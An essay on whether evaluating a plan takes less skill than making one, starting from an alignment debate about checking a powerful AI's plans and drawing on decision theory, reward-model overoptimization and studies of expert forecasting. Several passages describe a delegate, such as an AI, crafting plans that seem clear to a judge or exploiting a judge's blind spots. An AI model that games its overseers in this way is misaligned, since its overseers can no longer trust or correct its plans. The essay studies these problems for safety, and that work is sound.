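Several researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated for years how much easier it is to judge a plan than to produce one. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that people could not safely use a powerful AI's plan for a decisive intervention in the world because they could not check it. He said the AI would understand the domain better than they did and foresee consequences they missed.

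Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, easier to see that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to come up with the theory, and much easier to verify that a graphics chip is good than to build one.

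These examples are persuasive, but several involve checking results. An engineer can test a finished chip by running programs on it, and physicists evaluating quantum mechanics already had many of the measurements it had to explain. Christiano believed that it is also almost certainly easier to evaluate a chip's design and manufacturing process than to create them. That is plan evaluation, but he noted that he had less first-hand experience of it.

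The judges in his examples also have training in the field. He observed that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist, who has had years of such training, can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. This is good evidence against parity, the view that a judge needs as much skill as the planner, but it is little evidence about how well a judge with no training would do.

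John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagreed with Christiano about most fields. He argued that expertise is usually no easier to verify than to generate, because most of the difficulty is in working out what to ask and what to pay attention to. A client who knows nothing about programming can see that a program runs, but won't think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later.

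Christiano also thought it easier to recognise a good encryption method than to make one. Another participant guessed in response that designing AES, a widely used method, might have taken only a tenth of the effort that people had already put into learning how to recognise a good method, including which attacks it has to withstand. Both could be right, since the designers also needed to know about the attacks. But if the guess is roughly right, someone who only wants to judge such methods must still acquire most of the designers' competence.

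Wentworth's best-known counterexample comes from programming. A program *halts* if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone who knows a little programming can write one that halts, for example by telling the computer to print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Making something with a certain property can therefore be trivial even when recognising that property in someone else's work is impossible in general. In this case, the writer can choose a program that is easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program.

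Christiano answered that a checker may send back anything unclear. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies might take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can ask for another. The delegate then has to supply a program that plainly halts or attach a proof that the checker can follow, which in effect turns the task back into one that comes with a test.

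Wentworth doubted that this would work against a delegate who is trying to get a bad plan accepted. Such a delegate will look for plans that seem clear to the judge, and the judge won't send those back. Christiano expected that somebody else could point out the trick and the judge could then confirm it, because a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to check. Another participant objected that confirming a reported flaw is much easier than confirming that a plan has none, which requires ruling out every possible flaw.

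Even when the delegate is honest, a judge who is free to reject plans will turn away good ones along with the bad. This matters little for programs, since a programmer can usually write another that does the same job and obviously halts. It can matter little for plans too. If the judge can recognise only one good plan in ten, and plans are easy to propose, the delegate can submit ten times as many. This works as long as this particular judge can easily see that some of the good plans are good.

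In New Orleans, however, the safety of any floodwall depended on the soil. An official who could not interpret the soil tests, and who rejected everything unclear, would have rejected the sound designs along with the unsound ones. A hundred more proposals would not have helped, and the city would have had no wall in the meantime. The official could have rejected fewer sound designs by learning to read a plot of soil strengths, which takes much less skill than designing a wall. Christiano's reply therefore works best for a judge who already knows something about the domain.

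### Castle Bravo

A bad plan can also seem clear when nobody has tried to deceive the judge. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers at the Los Alamos laboratory had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout reached the people of nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

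The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, so the designers counted on the lithium-6 for much of the yield. The rest was lithium-7, which they assumed would contribute almost nothing. But when a fast enough neutron strikes lithium-7, the nucleus can break up into helium, tritium and another neutron. The explosion produced enormous numbers of fast neutrons, so the lithium-7 added a great deal of tritium to the reaction.

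The prediction failed because the designers were wrong about one material in exactly the conditions their plan would create, not because fifty small errors added up. They also had no warning from experience, because the first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and no lithium.

A careful reader who knew no nuclear physics could have checked every line of the yield calculation, found the arithmetic correct and the reasoning consistent, and still expected 6 megatons. Seeing the danger required knowing what a fast neutron does to lithium-7, or at least asking whether anyone had measured it.

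## How accurate the judgement must be

How much skill a judge needs depends on the decision. The Castle Bravo designers were off by a factor of two and a half, an error that would ruin some decisions and hardly matter in others. A charity choosing among a hundred draft fundraising letters can benefit from even a slight ability to tell which ones will work, but a patient deciding whether to have radical surgery needs much better judgement.

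*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of decisions in drug research, measures a judge's skill by the correlation between the judge's estimates and the eventual outcomes. A judge who guesses has a correlation of 0, and one who always puts plans in the right order, with the right gaps between them, has a correlation of 1. The same scale can describe a laboratory test or a chemist's gut feeling. Nobody can measure the correlation from a single decision, but it helps in working out what a given amount of skill can achieve.

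### Ranking plans

Suppose that the true values of the available plans follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the judge's estimates do too, with correlation *r* between them. If a plan's estimate is *z* standard deviations above the average estimate, its true value is on average *r · z* standard deviations above the average plan. The best-looking of *n* plans has an estimate that is on average *e(n)* standard deviations above the mean, where *e(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. A judge who picks the best-looking plan therefore gains, compared with picking at random,

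*gain = r · e(n)*.

| Number of plans | *e(n)* | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 2.01 |

A weak judge choosing from a hundred plans gains slightly more than a skilled judge choosing from two. If the charity's letters raise $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, the weak judge's choice will bring in an extra $5,000, and even with the worst letter the charity loses only some postage.

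But the formula compares the chosen plan with an average one, and an average plan may be worse than doing nothing. If it is worse by one standard deviation, the plan the weak judge picks from a hundred is still half a standard deviation worse than doing nothing, while the skilled judge's pick is one standard deviation better.

More plans are also a poor substitute for skill when successes are rare. Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists could make and test far more molecules. In much of their model, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improves the share of correct choices more than testing ten times as many candidates does. They suspect that the industry's tests became faster but worse at predicting what would work in patients. The model shows how a small loss of skill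 could cancel a large gain in search, though it does not prove that this happened.

### Rejecting the worst

Some judges only have to weed out bad plans. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a guide to models that predict whether compounds are harmful, distinguishes using a model to remove the worst 20 per cent of candidates from using it to pick out the top 1 per cent. It recommends evaluating a model on the decision it will be used for.

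Suppose the worst 1 per cent of plans would be ruinous, and the judge rejects the fifth of plans that look worst. Under the same normal assumptions, a judge with a correlation of 0.8 catches about 98 per cent of the ruinous plans. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 catches about 38 per cent, so most of them get through. That is still better than rejecting a fifth at random, which would catch 20 per cent. The weaker judge also rejects about 8 per cent of the very best plans.

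A single correlation can understate a judge's ability. Someone who knows nothing about bridges but can spot inconsistent figures in a design may rate poor designs accurately, even if their ratings of good designs are worthless.

### Deciding whether to act at all

A judge who must accept or refuse one plan needs a probability of success as well as a ranking. Let *G* be the gain if the plan works and *L* the loss if it fails, both measured against doing nothing. Acting pays on average if *p · G* is greater than *(1 − p) · L*, which means that the probability of success *p* must exceed

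*p\* = L / (G + L)*.

Suppose a firm could save $1 million by moving its records to a new system, but would lose $9 million if the move destroyed them. The loss is nine times the gain, so *p\** is 0.9.

Suppose also that only one in ten of contractors' plans would work, and that the firm's judge approves 80 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones. Out of a thousand plans, the judge approves 80 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones, so only 80 of the 260 approved plans, or 31 per cent, are good. The judge is right about four plans in five, but most approved plans are bad because bad plans are so common. The firm loses $5.9 million on average if it acts on an approved plan.

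To reach 90 per cent, the judge could let through only about nine bad plans for every 80 good ones, which is 1 per cent of the bad plans instead of 20. Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*, the number of times likelier the judge is to pass a good plan than a bad one. The firm's judge has a ratio of 4 and needs 81. In general,

*required ratio = (L / G) × (bad plans per good plan)*,

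which here is 9 times 9. If failure cost only $400,000, the required ratio would be 3.6, and the same judge would already be good enough.

Even an exceptional judge can fall short of the higher standard. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good, and a judge with a correlation of 0.9 approves the tenth that look best. This judge needs 14 candidates to find each success, so about seven approvals in ten are correct. Under the same assumptions, the judge could be right nine times in ten by approving only roughly the top 4 per cent, but would then reject about two-thirds of the good plans. To be right as often, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would have to wait for a plan that looked better than roughly half a million others.

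Requiring several judges to agree raises the ratio quickly if their errors are independent. Four judges with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 256, although only 41 per cent of good plans would pass all four. Judges who share errors add much less. In the same example, one judge with a correlation of 0.9 with the truth does better than three used in sequence with correlations of 0.6 with the truth and with one another. The three go through 70 candidates for each success.

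### The optimizer's curse

Comparing a plan with the threshold requires a trustworthy estimate, and picking the best-looking plan makes its estimate less trustworthy. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because options whose estimates are too high by chance are more likely to be picked.

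Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans differ in value, because the best one can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures because a mistake in their original simulation made the disappointment look too small. If the three plans' true values are one unit apart, the judge picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If they are two units apart, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21.

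Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the judge would have expected before studying the plan:

*revised estimate = α · estimate + (1 − α) · prior expectation*,

where *α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)*. With unbiased estimates and independent errors, *α* is equal to *r²*. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 should therefore discard 96 per cent of a plan's apparent advantage. The best-looking of a hundred plans would seem to this judge to be 12.5 standard deviations better than average, and would really be half a standard deviation better. For a judge with a correlation of 0.8 it would seem 3.1 better and really be 2.0 better.

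If the judge is equally unsure about every plan, shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged. The charity should still send the letter that looks best, but should budget for it to raise less than first estimated. The firm may have to change its decision, because the shrunken estimate may no longer justify the risk.

The order does change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes, half of them well studied and half speculative. Both groups were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative programmes had errors four times as large. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93 per cent of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

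The correction worked well in titotal's simulation, where the size of the errors was known. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta's many online experiments to decide how far to shrink the estimates for the experiments the company selects for launch. A delegator making a one-off decision has no such data, and one who doesn't know the domain may have little idea how large the errors are.

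The curse is relevant to an old argument about why big construction projects cost more than planned. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, blames promoters' incentives. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013), he argues that promoters underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, so the projects that look best on paper turn out worst. But Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that overruns can occur even when forecasts are honest. They took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects, added random errors to the costs and benefits, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. With errors of about 30 per cent, the selected projects' costs and benefits were each about 15 per cent worse than forecast.

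A stricter cut-off increased this bias, because a project then needed more luck to qualify. The selected projects were still much better than a random selection, so the forecasts were useful. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that promoters may also lie, but argue that overruns alone do not prove it.

### Plans made to please the judge

If promoters do shape their proposals to win approval, the formulas above overstate the value of the judge's skill. They treat a plan's errors as unrelated to what the judge likes, but a delegate who knows the judge's preferences can look for plans that the judge will overrate.

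This example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Suppose that of every hundred plans, 49 are good and worth 6, 49 are mediocre and worth 4, and two are showy and worth 3. The judge's score is 60 per cent true worth and 40 per cent polish, which is 10 for showy plans and 2 for the rest. Good plans then score 4.4, mediocre ones 3.2 and showy ones 5.8. Across all the plans, the score correlates at about 0.75 with true worth, which sounds like considerable skill.

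A plan picked at random is worth 4.96 on average. The top-scoring plan of five is worth 5.66, but the top-scoring plan of a hundred is worth only 3.40, because a hundred plans will probably include a showy one that the judge overrates. A delegate who has noticed this weakness can hand over a showy plan on the first attempt.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed this rise and fall in an experiment with AI judges. They treated the scores of one large model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote up to 60,000 answers to a question, and a small judge picked its favourite. The true score of the chosen answer followed the formula

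*true gain = d · (α − β · d)*,

where *d* grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, and *α* and *β* are constants for each judge (this *α* is unrelated to the shrinkage factor). The *α* part behaves much like the ranking formula. The *β* part is a penalty that grows faster, so the gain peaks when *d* is *α/2β* and then declines. Larger judges had a smaller *β*. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained the language model against the judge. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so a delegate who tried to could do more damage than the formula predicts.

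Picking plans with ever higher scores can improve or worsen the result, depending partly on how the judge's errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that it keeps improving the result if true values and errors are both normally distributed and true values vary more than errors. They also give an example in which it drives the true value towards its minimum, because errors are occasionally enormous and the largest tend to occur where true value is low. The judge's worst errors can therefore matter more than the typical ones, and a judge who knows little about the domain is poorly placed to know what they are.

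Language models made such errors easy to exploit in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send short written proposals. Before language models, the estimated correlation between a proposal's fit to the job and the worker's ability was 0.55, because tailoring took effort, which abler workers were more willing to make. By the ranking formula, an employer who picked the best-tailored of ten proposals would gain about 0.85 standard deviations of ability. Once language models could do the tailoring, it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

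Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters became available on a large job platform, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52 per cent, and employers relied more on work histories. A delegator judging an unprecedented plan has no such record of past results.

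### What a judge below the threshold can do

The firm with the records should probably decline its plan, which has a 31 per cent chance of success against a threshold of 90 per cent. Declining costs the firm $1 million whenever the plan would have worked, but on average that is much less than the cost of accepting. Declining is harder to defend when doing nothing is dangerous. If the old system were certain to fail at a cost of $6 million, the new plan would gain $7 million relative to inaction if it worked and lose $3 million if it didn't. The threshold would then drop to 30 per cent, and the firm should go ahead with the same plan.

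The firm could instead wait and find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds for this choice. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, above the upper one they should treat, and between them they should test first. For the firm, even a perfect test would be worth only about $310,000, because it would save $1 million in the 31 per cent of cases where the plan works. The fees and the cost of delay must total less than that. Waiting helps only if it produces information, for instance from a small trial.

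Insurance would cover the $9 million, but an insurer who knew no more than the firm would charge at least $6.2 million. The policy makes sense if the insurer can judge the plan better than the firm can. For example, an insurer whose engineers put the risk of failure at 3 per cent could charge $270,000 plus expenses. Partial cover also lowers the threshold, though the premium reduces the gain, and compensation is of limited use if someone dies.

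A reversible plan reduces the loss from failure. The firm could keep the old system running until the new one was shown to work. If this cost $200,000, success would be worth $800,000 and failure would cost $200,000. The threshold would then be 20 per cent, and a 31 per cent chance of success would be enough to go ahead. If it cost $400,000, the threshold would be 40 per cent and the firm should still decline.

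Spreading bets helps when a plan is worth trying but its failure would be ruinous. Suppose a venture has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the investor's money and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. Putting everything into one such venture carries a 40 per cent chance of ruin, but dividing the money equally among ten independent ventures carries only about a 0.01 per cent chance of losing everything. Spreading bets doesn't help with plans that lose money on average, since ten small bad bets lose as much as one large one. Some projects also can't be divided. A city can't split its money among ten flood barriers, because each would be too low to keep the water out. Where division is possible, it requires backing plans that look worse than the favourite. Backing the ten best-looking plans out of a hundred, instead of only the best-looking one, loses about 30 per cent of the gain from ranking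 them.

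## How well domain experts foresee results

Estimates that correlate at 0.8 with actual results can support decisions that estimates at 0.2 cannot, so a delegator would want to know which figure is closer for a trained expert. Delegators can rarely learn this from ordinary experience, because organisations carry out only the plans their experts approve, and nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have done. In a fair test, experts judge a set of plans and somebody then carries out all of them, whatever the experts thought.

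### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, made this comparison for research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, they had collected ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts scored the ideas without knowing their source and, on average, gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

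For the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea, chosen at random from the topics they preferred. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and people the other 19. Each researcher had three months, spent about 100 hours running the experiments, and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

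| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation of early and late scores, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

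Effectiveness means how well the method works compared with existing ones. On the later reviewers' scale, 6 meant noticeable improvements on some tests, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant the method was mostly no better than existing ones. The early reviewers therefore expected the typical AI idea to be a modest success, but it was closer to a failure.

After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on all four measures, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score significant, but reviews of the same project are not independent of one another. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores between the two rounds, and that difference is significant on every measure, even with one data point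 per idea.

The experts were right about the effectiveness of the average human idea but had almost no success in telling which ideas would work. The average score hardly changed, but the correlation between early and late scores was only 0.02. For the AI ideas the correlation was 0.17, so someone who picked the idea with the highest early score out of ten would gain about a quarter of a standard deviation over picking at random.

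These correlations are uncertain. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54. The late scores are reviewers' opinions, formed after reading a paper and its results, and disagreement among them pushes any correlation towards zero. The experts may therefore have had some foresight, though a correlation near 0.8 looks unlikely. The ideas were also all of one kind, new ways of prompting a language model that a researcher could test within three months.

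Changes made to the ideas along the way explain little of the fall. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from a person or from the AI. In six of the AI's projects, they replaced an expensive evaluation by human raters with an automatic one, and reviewers complained about at least one of these replacements. But leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

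In the written reviews, Si and colleagues found that many early reviewers had assumed the method would work and judged how good the paper would be in that case. One admitted that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and then praised the paper it would make if the experiments succeeded. Later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed weaknesses that the early reviewers had mostly passed over, such as missing comparisons with rival methods and heavy computing requirements.

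A careful reader could have foreseen some of these problems. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist, and the researcher who had to run the experiment removed it. Someone who has to carry out a plan must work out where to get everything it needs, but a reviewer who only has to score it can skip that step. So part of the gap may reflect how the experts read the proposals rather than a limit on what they could have predicted.

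Good writing can also mislead a judge who has only the text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and letting the judge consult retrieved literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge could not know that, and the originals had at least survived an experiment.

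### Knowing what one can predict

Natural scientists do not seem to foresee results much more often. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recently published experiments into 405 questions, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Each question describes an experiment and what the scientists measured, and asks for the result. About 40 per cent are multiple-choice, and the rest require a written answer or a number.

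Experts answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly. Three-quarters of the experts held doctorates, and none had helped to write the questions. A person would score between 10 and 13 per cent by guessing at the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options, and getting everything else wrong. The experts scored 9 per cent in chemistry, 23 per cent in biology and 26 per cent in physics.

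The 20 per cent figure probably understates what the best-placed specialist could do. Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by specialism, but some matches look loose. For example, the backgrounds they list for experts on the quantum and atomic physics questions include zoology.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they rated 1, and about 80 per cent of the time on questions they rated 5. The top rating must have been uncommon, because the experts' overall accuracy would have been above 20 per cent if they had given it to more than about a fifth of the questions.

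In one published answer, an expert predicted a result largely by remembering an earlier one and knowing that it applied. The expert had to predict a ratio that describes how the number of protons varies from one collision between gold nuclei to the next. The expert answered 0.4, at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the result very feasible to predict. Theory put the ratio at 1 or less, but the expert relied mainly on remembering that an earlier run of the same detector had given about 0.4.

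Sehwag and colleagues put the same questions to 15 AI models without access to the web:

- **OpenAI:** o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- **Meta:** Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- **Alibaba:** Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- **DeepSeek:** DeepSeek v3

The models were right between 14 and 26 per cent of the time, so some of them beat the experts. But their accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whether or not they rated a result as predictable. They did better on the questions that the human experts had rated as predictable, which means the experts' ratings reflected something about the questions themselves, not only what each expert knew.

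All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not measure current AI. The models' accuracy correlated at about 0.46 with their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, so newer models that do better on that test may well predict experiments better too. Better accuracy would not necessarily make their confidence a reliable guide to which predictions are correct.

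### Why this matters most for one-off decisions

Suppose a company can build a factory around a new alloy. It gains $1 million if its adviser has correctly predicted how the alloy behaves and loses $1.5 million if not, so the prediction needs at least a 60 per cent chance of being right for the company to break even. One adviser is right 20 per cent of the time and cannot tell which predictions are the good ones. Building the factory on one of these predictions loses $1 million on average, so the company should never do it. Another adviser is also right 20 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time on questions that the adviser calls predictable. If the question about the alloy is one of these, building the factory gains $500,000 on average.

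A company that made hundreds of such bets could learn from its own records which kinds of prediction to trust, even if its advisers didn't know. A company building a single factory has no such records, so before it spends the money, it has to rely mainly on the adviser's own statement of how far to trust the prediction to tell a sound one from a guess.

Experts who know that they cannot predict a result still cannot predict it. If a city's engineers honestly say they cannot tell how a novel flood barrier will behave, the city still has to decide whether to build it. Experts who are well calibrated over hundreds of questions can also misjudge how confident to be on the one that matters. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that lithium-7 would add almost nothing to the yield, and that assumption gave them no reason to think the yield would be hard to predict.

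### Whether the missing ingredient is facts

A list of relevant facts may help a delegator only a little. Sehwag and colleagues gave models background notes that an expert had written for each question, drawn mostly from earlier studies. The notes raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and by between 1.2 and 5.8 points depending on the model. Most models did worse with notes they wrote themselves than with no notes, and adding their own notes to the expert's rarely helped.

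When asked directly, every model could already supply more than 70 per cent of what the experts had written down. Yet most models became less accurate when the researchers removed those facts from the notes. The notes evidently helped by picking out which facts mattered, which fits John Wentworth's view that much of expertise lies in knowing what to pay attention to. But the gain was only three points, and the models still got most of the questions wrong even when given the relevant facts. A delegator who asks an expert for a briefing should therefore not expect the briefing alone to make predictions reliable.

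The form of the question made a larger difference. Models did best on multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy fell when the researchers removed the options and changed nothing else. Someone judging a plan seldom has a list of four possible outcomes that includes the true one. The official reading the New Orleans floodwall design would have had to think of a gap behind the wall before asking whether one would open.

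### Reviewers who choose what to fund

Committees that fund research regularly judge plans, and there are long records of their decisions. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. She found that they were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes how she separated the two. She linked almost 100,000 grant applications to their review committees, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so applicants with many close reviewers may simply be better scientists. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different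 numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. In this draft, she estimated that each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Li measured the quality of applications, including those the committees turned down, by matching their titles to later papers and counting the citations. This was possible because applicants for large NIH grants often submit research that is nearly complete, and publish it whether or not they get the money. Close reviewers favoured their own field, but they also made committees better at telling strong applications in that field from weak ones.

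The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published paper, reports that excluding the close reviewers from the committees would, on balance, lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent. The difference is small, but it is between close specialists and other accomplished biomedical scientists. A reviewer who knew no biology might do far worse than either.

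If the research was nearly complete, the record also overstates the reviewers' foresight, because they had preliminary results to look at and were partly checking results instead of predicting them. Someone judging a flood barrier from drawings has no preliminary results to check.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied proposals at an earlier stage, when they were little more than hypotheses. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The scientists and applicants did not know each other's identities.

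Scientists who had never published on these diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how much each proposal's topics overlapped with the evaluator's publications. Evaluators with the least overlap scored a proposal about a point higher than those with the most, on a scale where scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. They argue that this is most likely because specialists notice more of a proposal's problems, while everyone can see its strengths. They found little sign that rivalry was responsible, since the pattern was similar for senior and junior scientists and was no stronger for proposals that were both novel and close to the evaluator's work.

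Closeness hurt applicants at the medical school, although it helped them at the NIH. This may be because NIH reviewers know whose work they are discussing and argue about it in a room with colleagues, whereas the medical school's evaluators worked alone and saw no names.

If specialists do see more flaws, they should be especially useful for rejecting bad plans. But Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so their study cannot show that the harsher scores were more accurate. The choice of judges did matter a great deal. Ranking the proposals by the scores of their closest evaluators, instead of by everyone's, moved a proposal by 32 places on average, though some of that movement is chance because a ranking based on fewer scores is noisier.

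The evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those combining topics that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. Moderate novelty did not lower scores. This finding is less secure than the one about closeness, because it rests on 689 scores, and without statistical adjustments for the topic, the author's record and other features of the proposal, the effect is small and could be due to chance. The low scores may also have been justified, since unusual ideas may fail more often. Even so, experts have the least relevant experience when a delegator asks them to judge a plan without precedent.

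### Necessary but perhaps not sufficient

These studies are a problem for the argument that a delegator who cannot check results needs substantial domain competence. If experienced researchers can barely tell which of 19 ideas will work, a delegator could spend years becoming one of them and still be unable to judge the next idea. Domain competence would then be necessary but not sufficient for judging plans.

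The studies above cannot show whether a delegator needs domain competence, because all their judges had scientific training and none of the studies included laymen for comparison. One could argue that competence is unnecessary, because if an expert's prediction is nearly useless, an ignorant delegator loses little by being unable to make it.

Research is also an unusually hard test of foresight. Scientists seldom run an experiment whose result they already know, so published experiments are mostly those whose results were in doubt. An engineer designing an ordinary floodwall, by contrast, works with clay, steel and water, whose behaviour engineers have measured for generations. The SciPredict questions that experts rated as predictable are a better guide to such work, and on those the experts were right four times in five. The danger in New Orleans was predictable in this way, because established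 engineering principles were enough to reveal it.

The research studies also mostly compare good proposals with each other, and these are much harder to tell apart than a competent proposal and a hopeless one. The American Economic Association mentions a suggestion that funders reject the obviously deficient applications and choose among the rest by lottery. Experts would then look for flaws but no longer pick winners. Li's results suggest that a lottery would discard some real information, though perhaps not much.

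The harm done by weak foresight depends on how easily people can test the plans they choose. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how the company's AI agent Co-Scientist, given the problem in 2024, returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked first the team's own explanation, which was still unpublished. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his team had already done the work. A laboratory without those results would have had to decide which of the five plausible explanations to test first.

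Google DeepMind describes a new validation bottleneck in science, because an AI agent can propose explanations much faster than a laboratory can test them. Even poor judgement about which to test first is useful, as it was for the charity with a hundred letters, because a laboratory whose hypothesis fails can try the next. A city choosing a flood barrier with equally poor judgement could build only one design, and would not find out whether it worked until a storm came.

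## Whether general reasoning can replace domain knowledge

If years of training improve foresight so little, a delegator might skip the training and rely on careful thinking. *General reasoning* means skills that apply across fields, such as logic, statistics, spotting contradictions and using *base rates* (the share of similar plans that succeed). A good auditor may have all of these skills but lack domain knowledge, such as knowledge of soil.

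### A thousand almond trees

Suppose a village cooperative receives a plan to plant 1,000 almond trees, all of the Nonpareil variety, on two hectares. The trees will take about three years to bear nuts, and the cooperative can afford only one planting. Its treasurer is an excellent auditor who has never farmed.

She can find a good deal wrong with the plan. It puts the trees six metres apart in both directions, so each tree needs 36 square metres and the orchard needs 3.6 hectares. The budget includes irrigation pipes, but the forecast of running costs omits water. Nobody has explained who will pick the nuts, so she asks. She also learns that only half of the new orchards in the region were still in business after ten years, so she doubts a promise of near-certain profit.

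Even after the planner corrects all this, the orchard would produce almost no nuts, because Nonpareil trees cannot fertilise one another. Growers plant rows of other varieties among them and bring in bees. Even if every statement in the plan is true, the treasurer cannot deduce from the plan that the trees need pollen from another variety.

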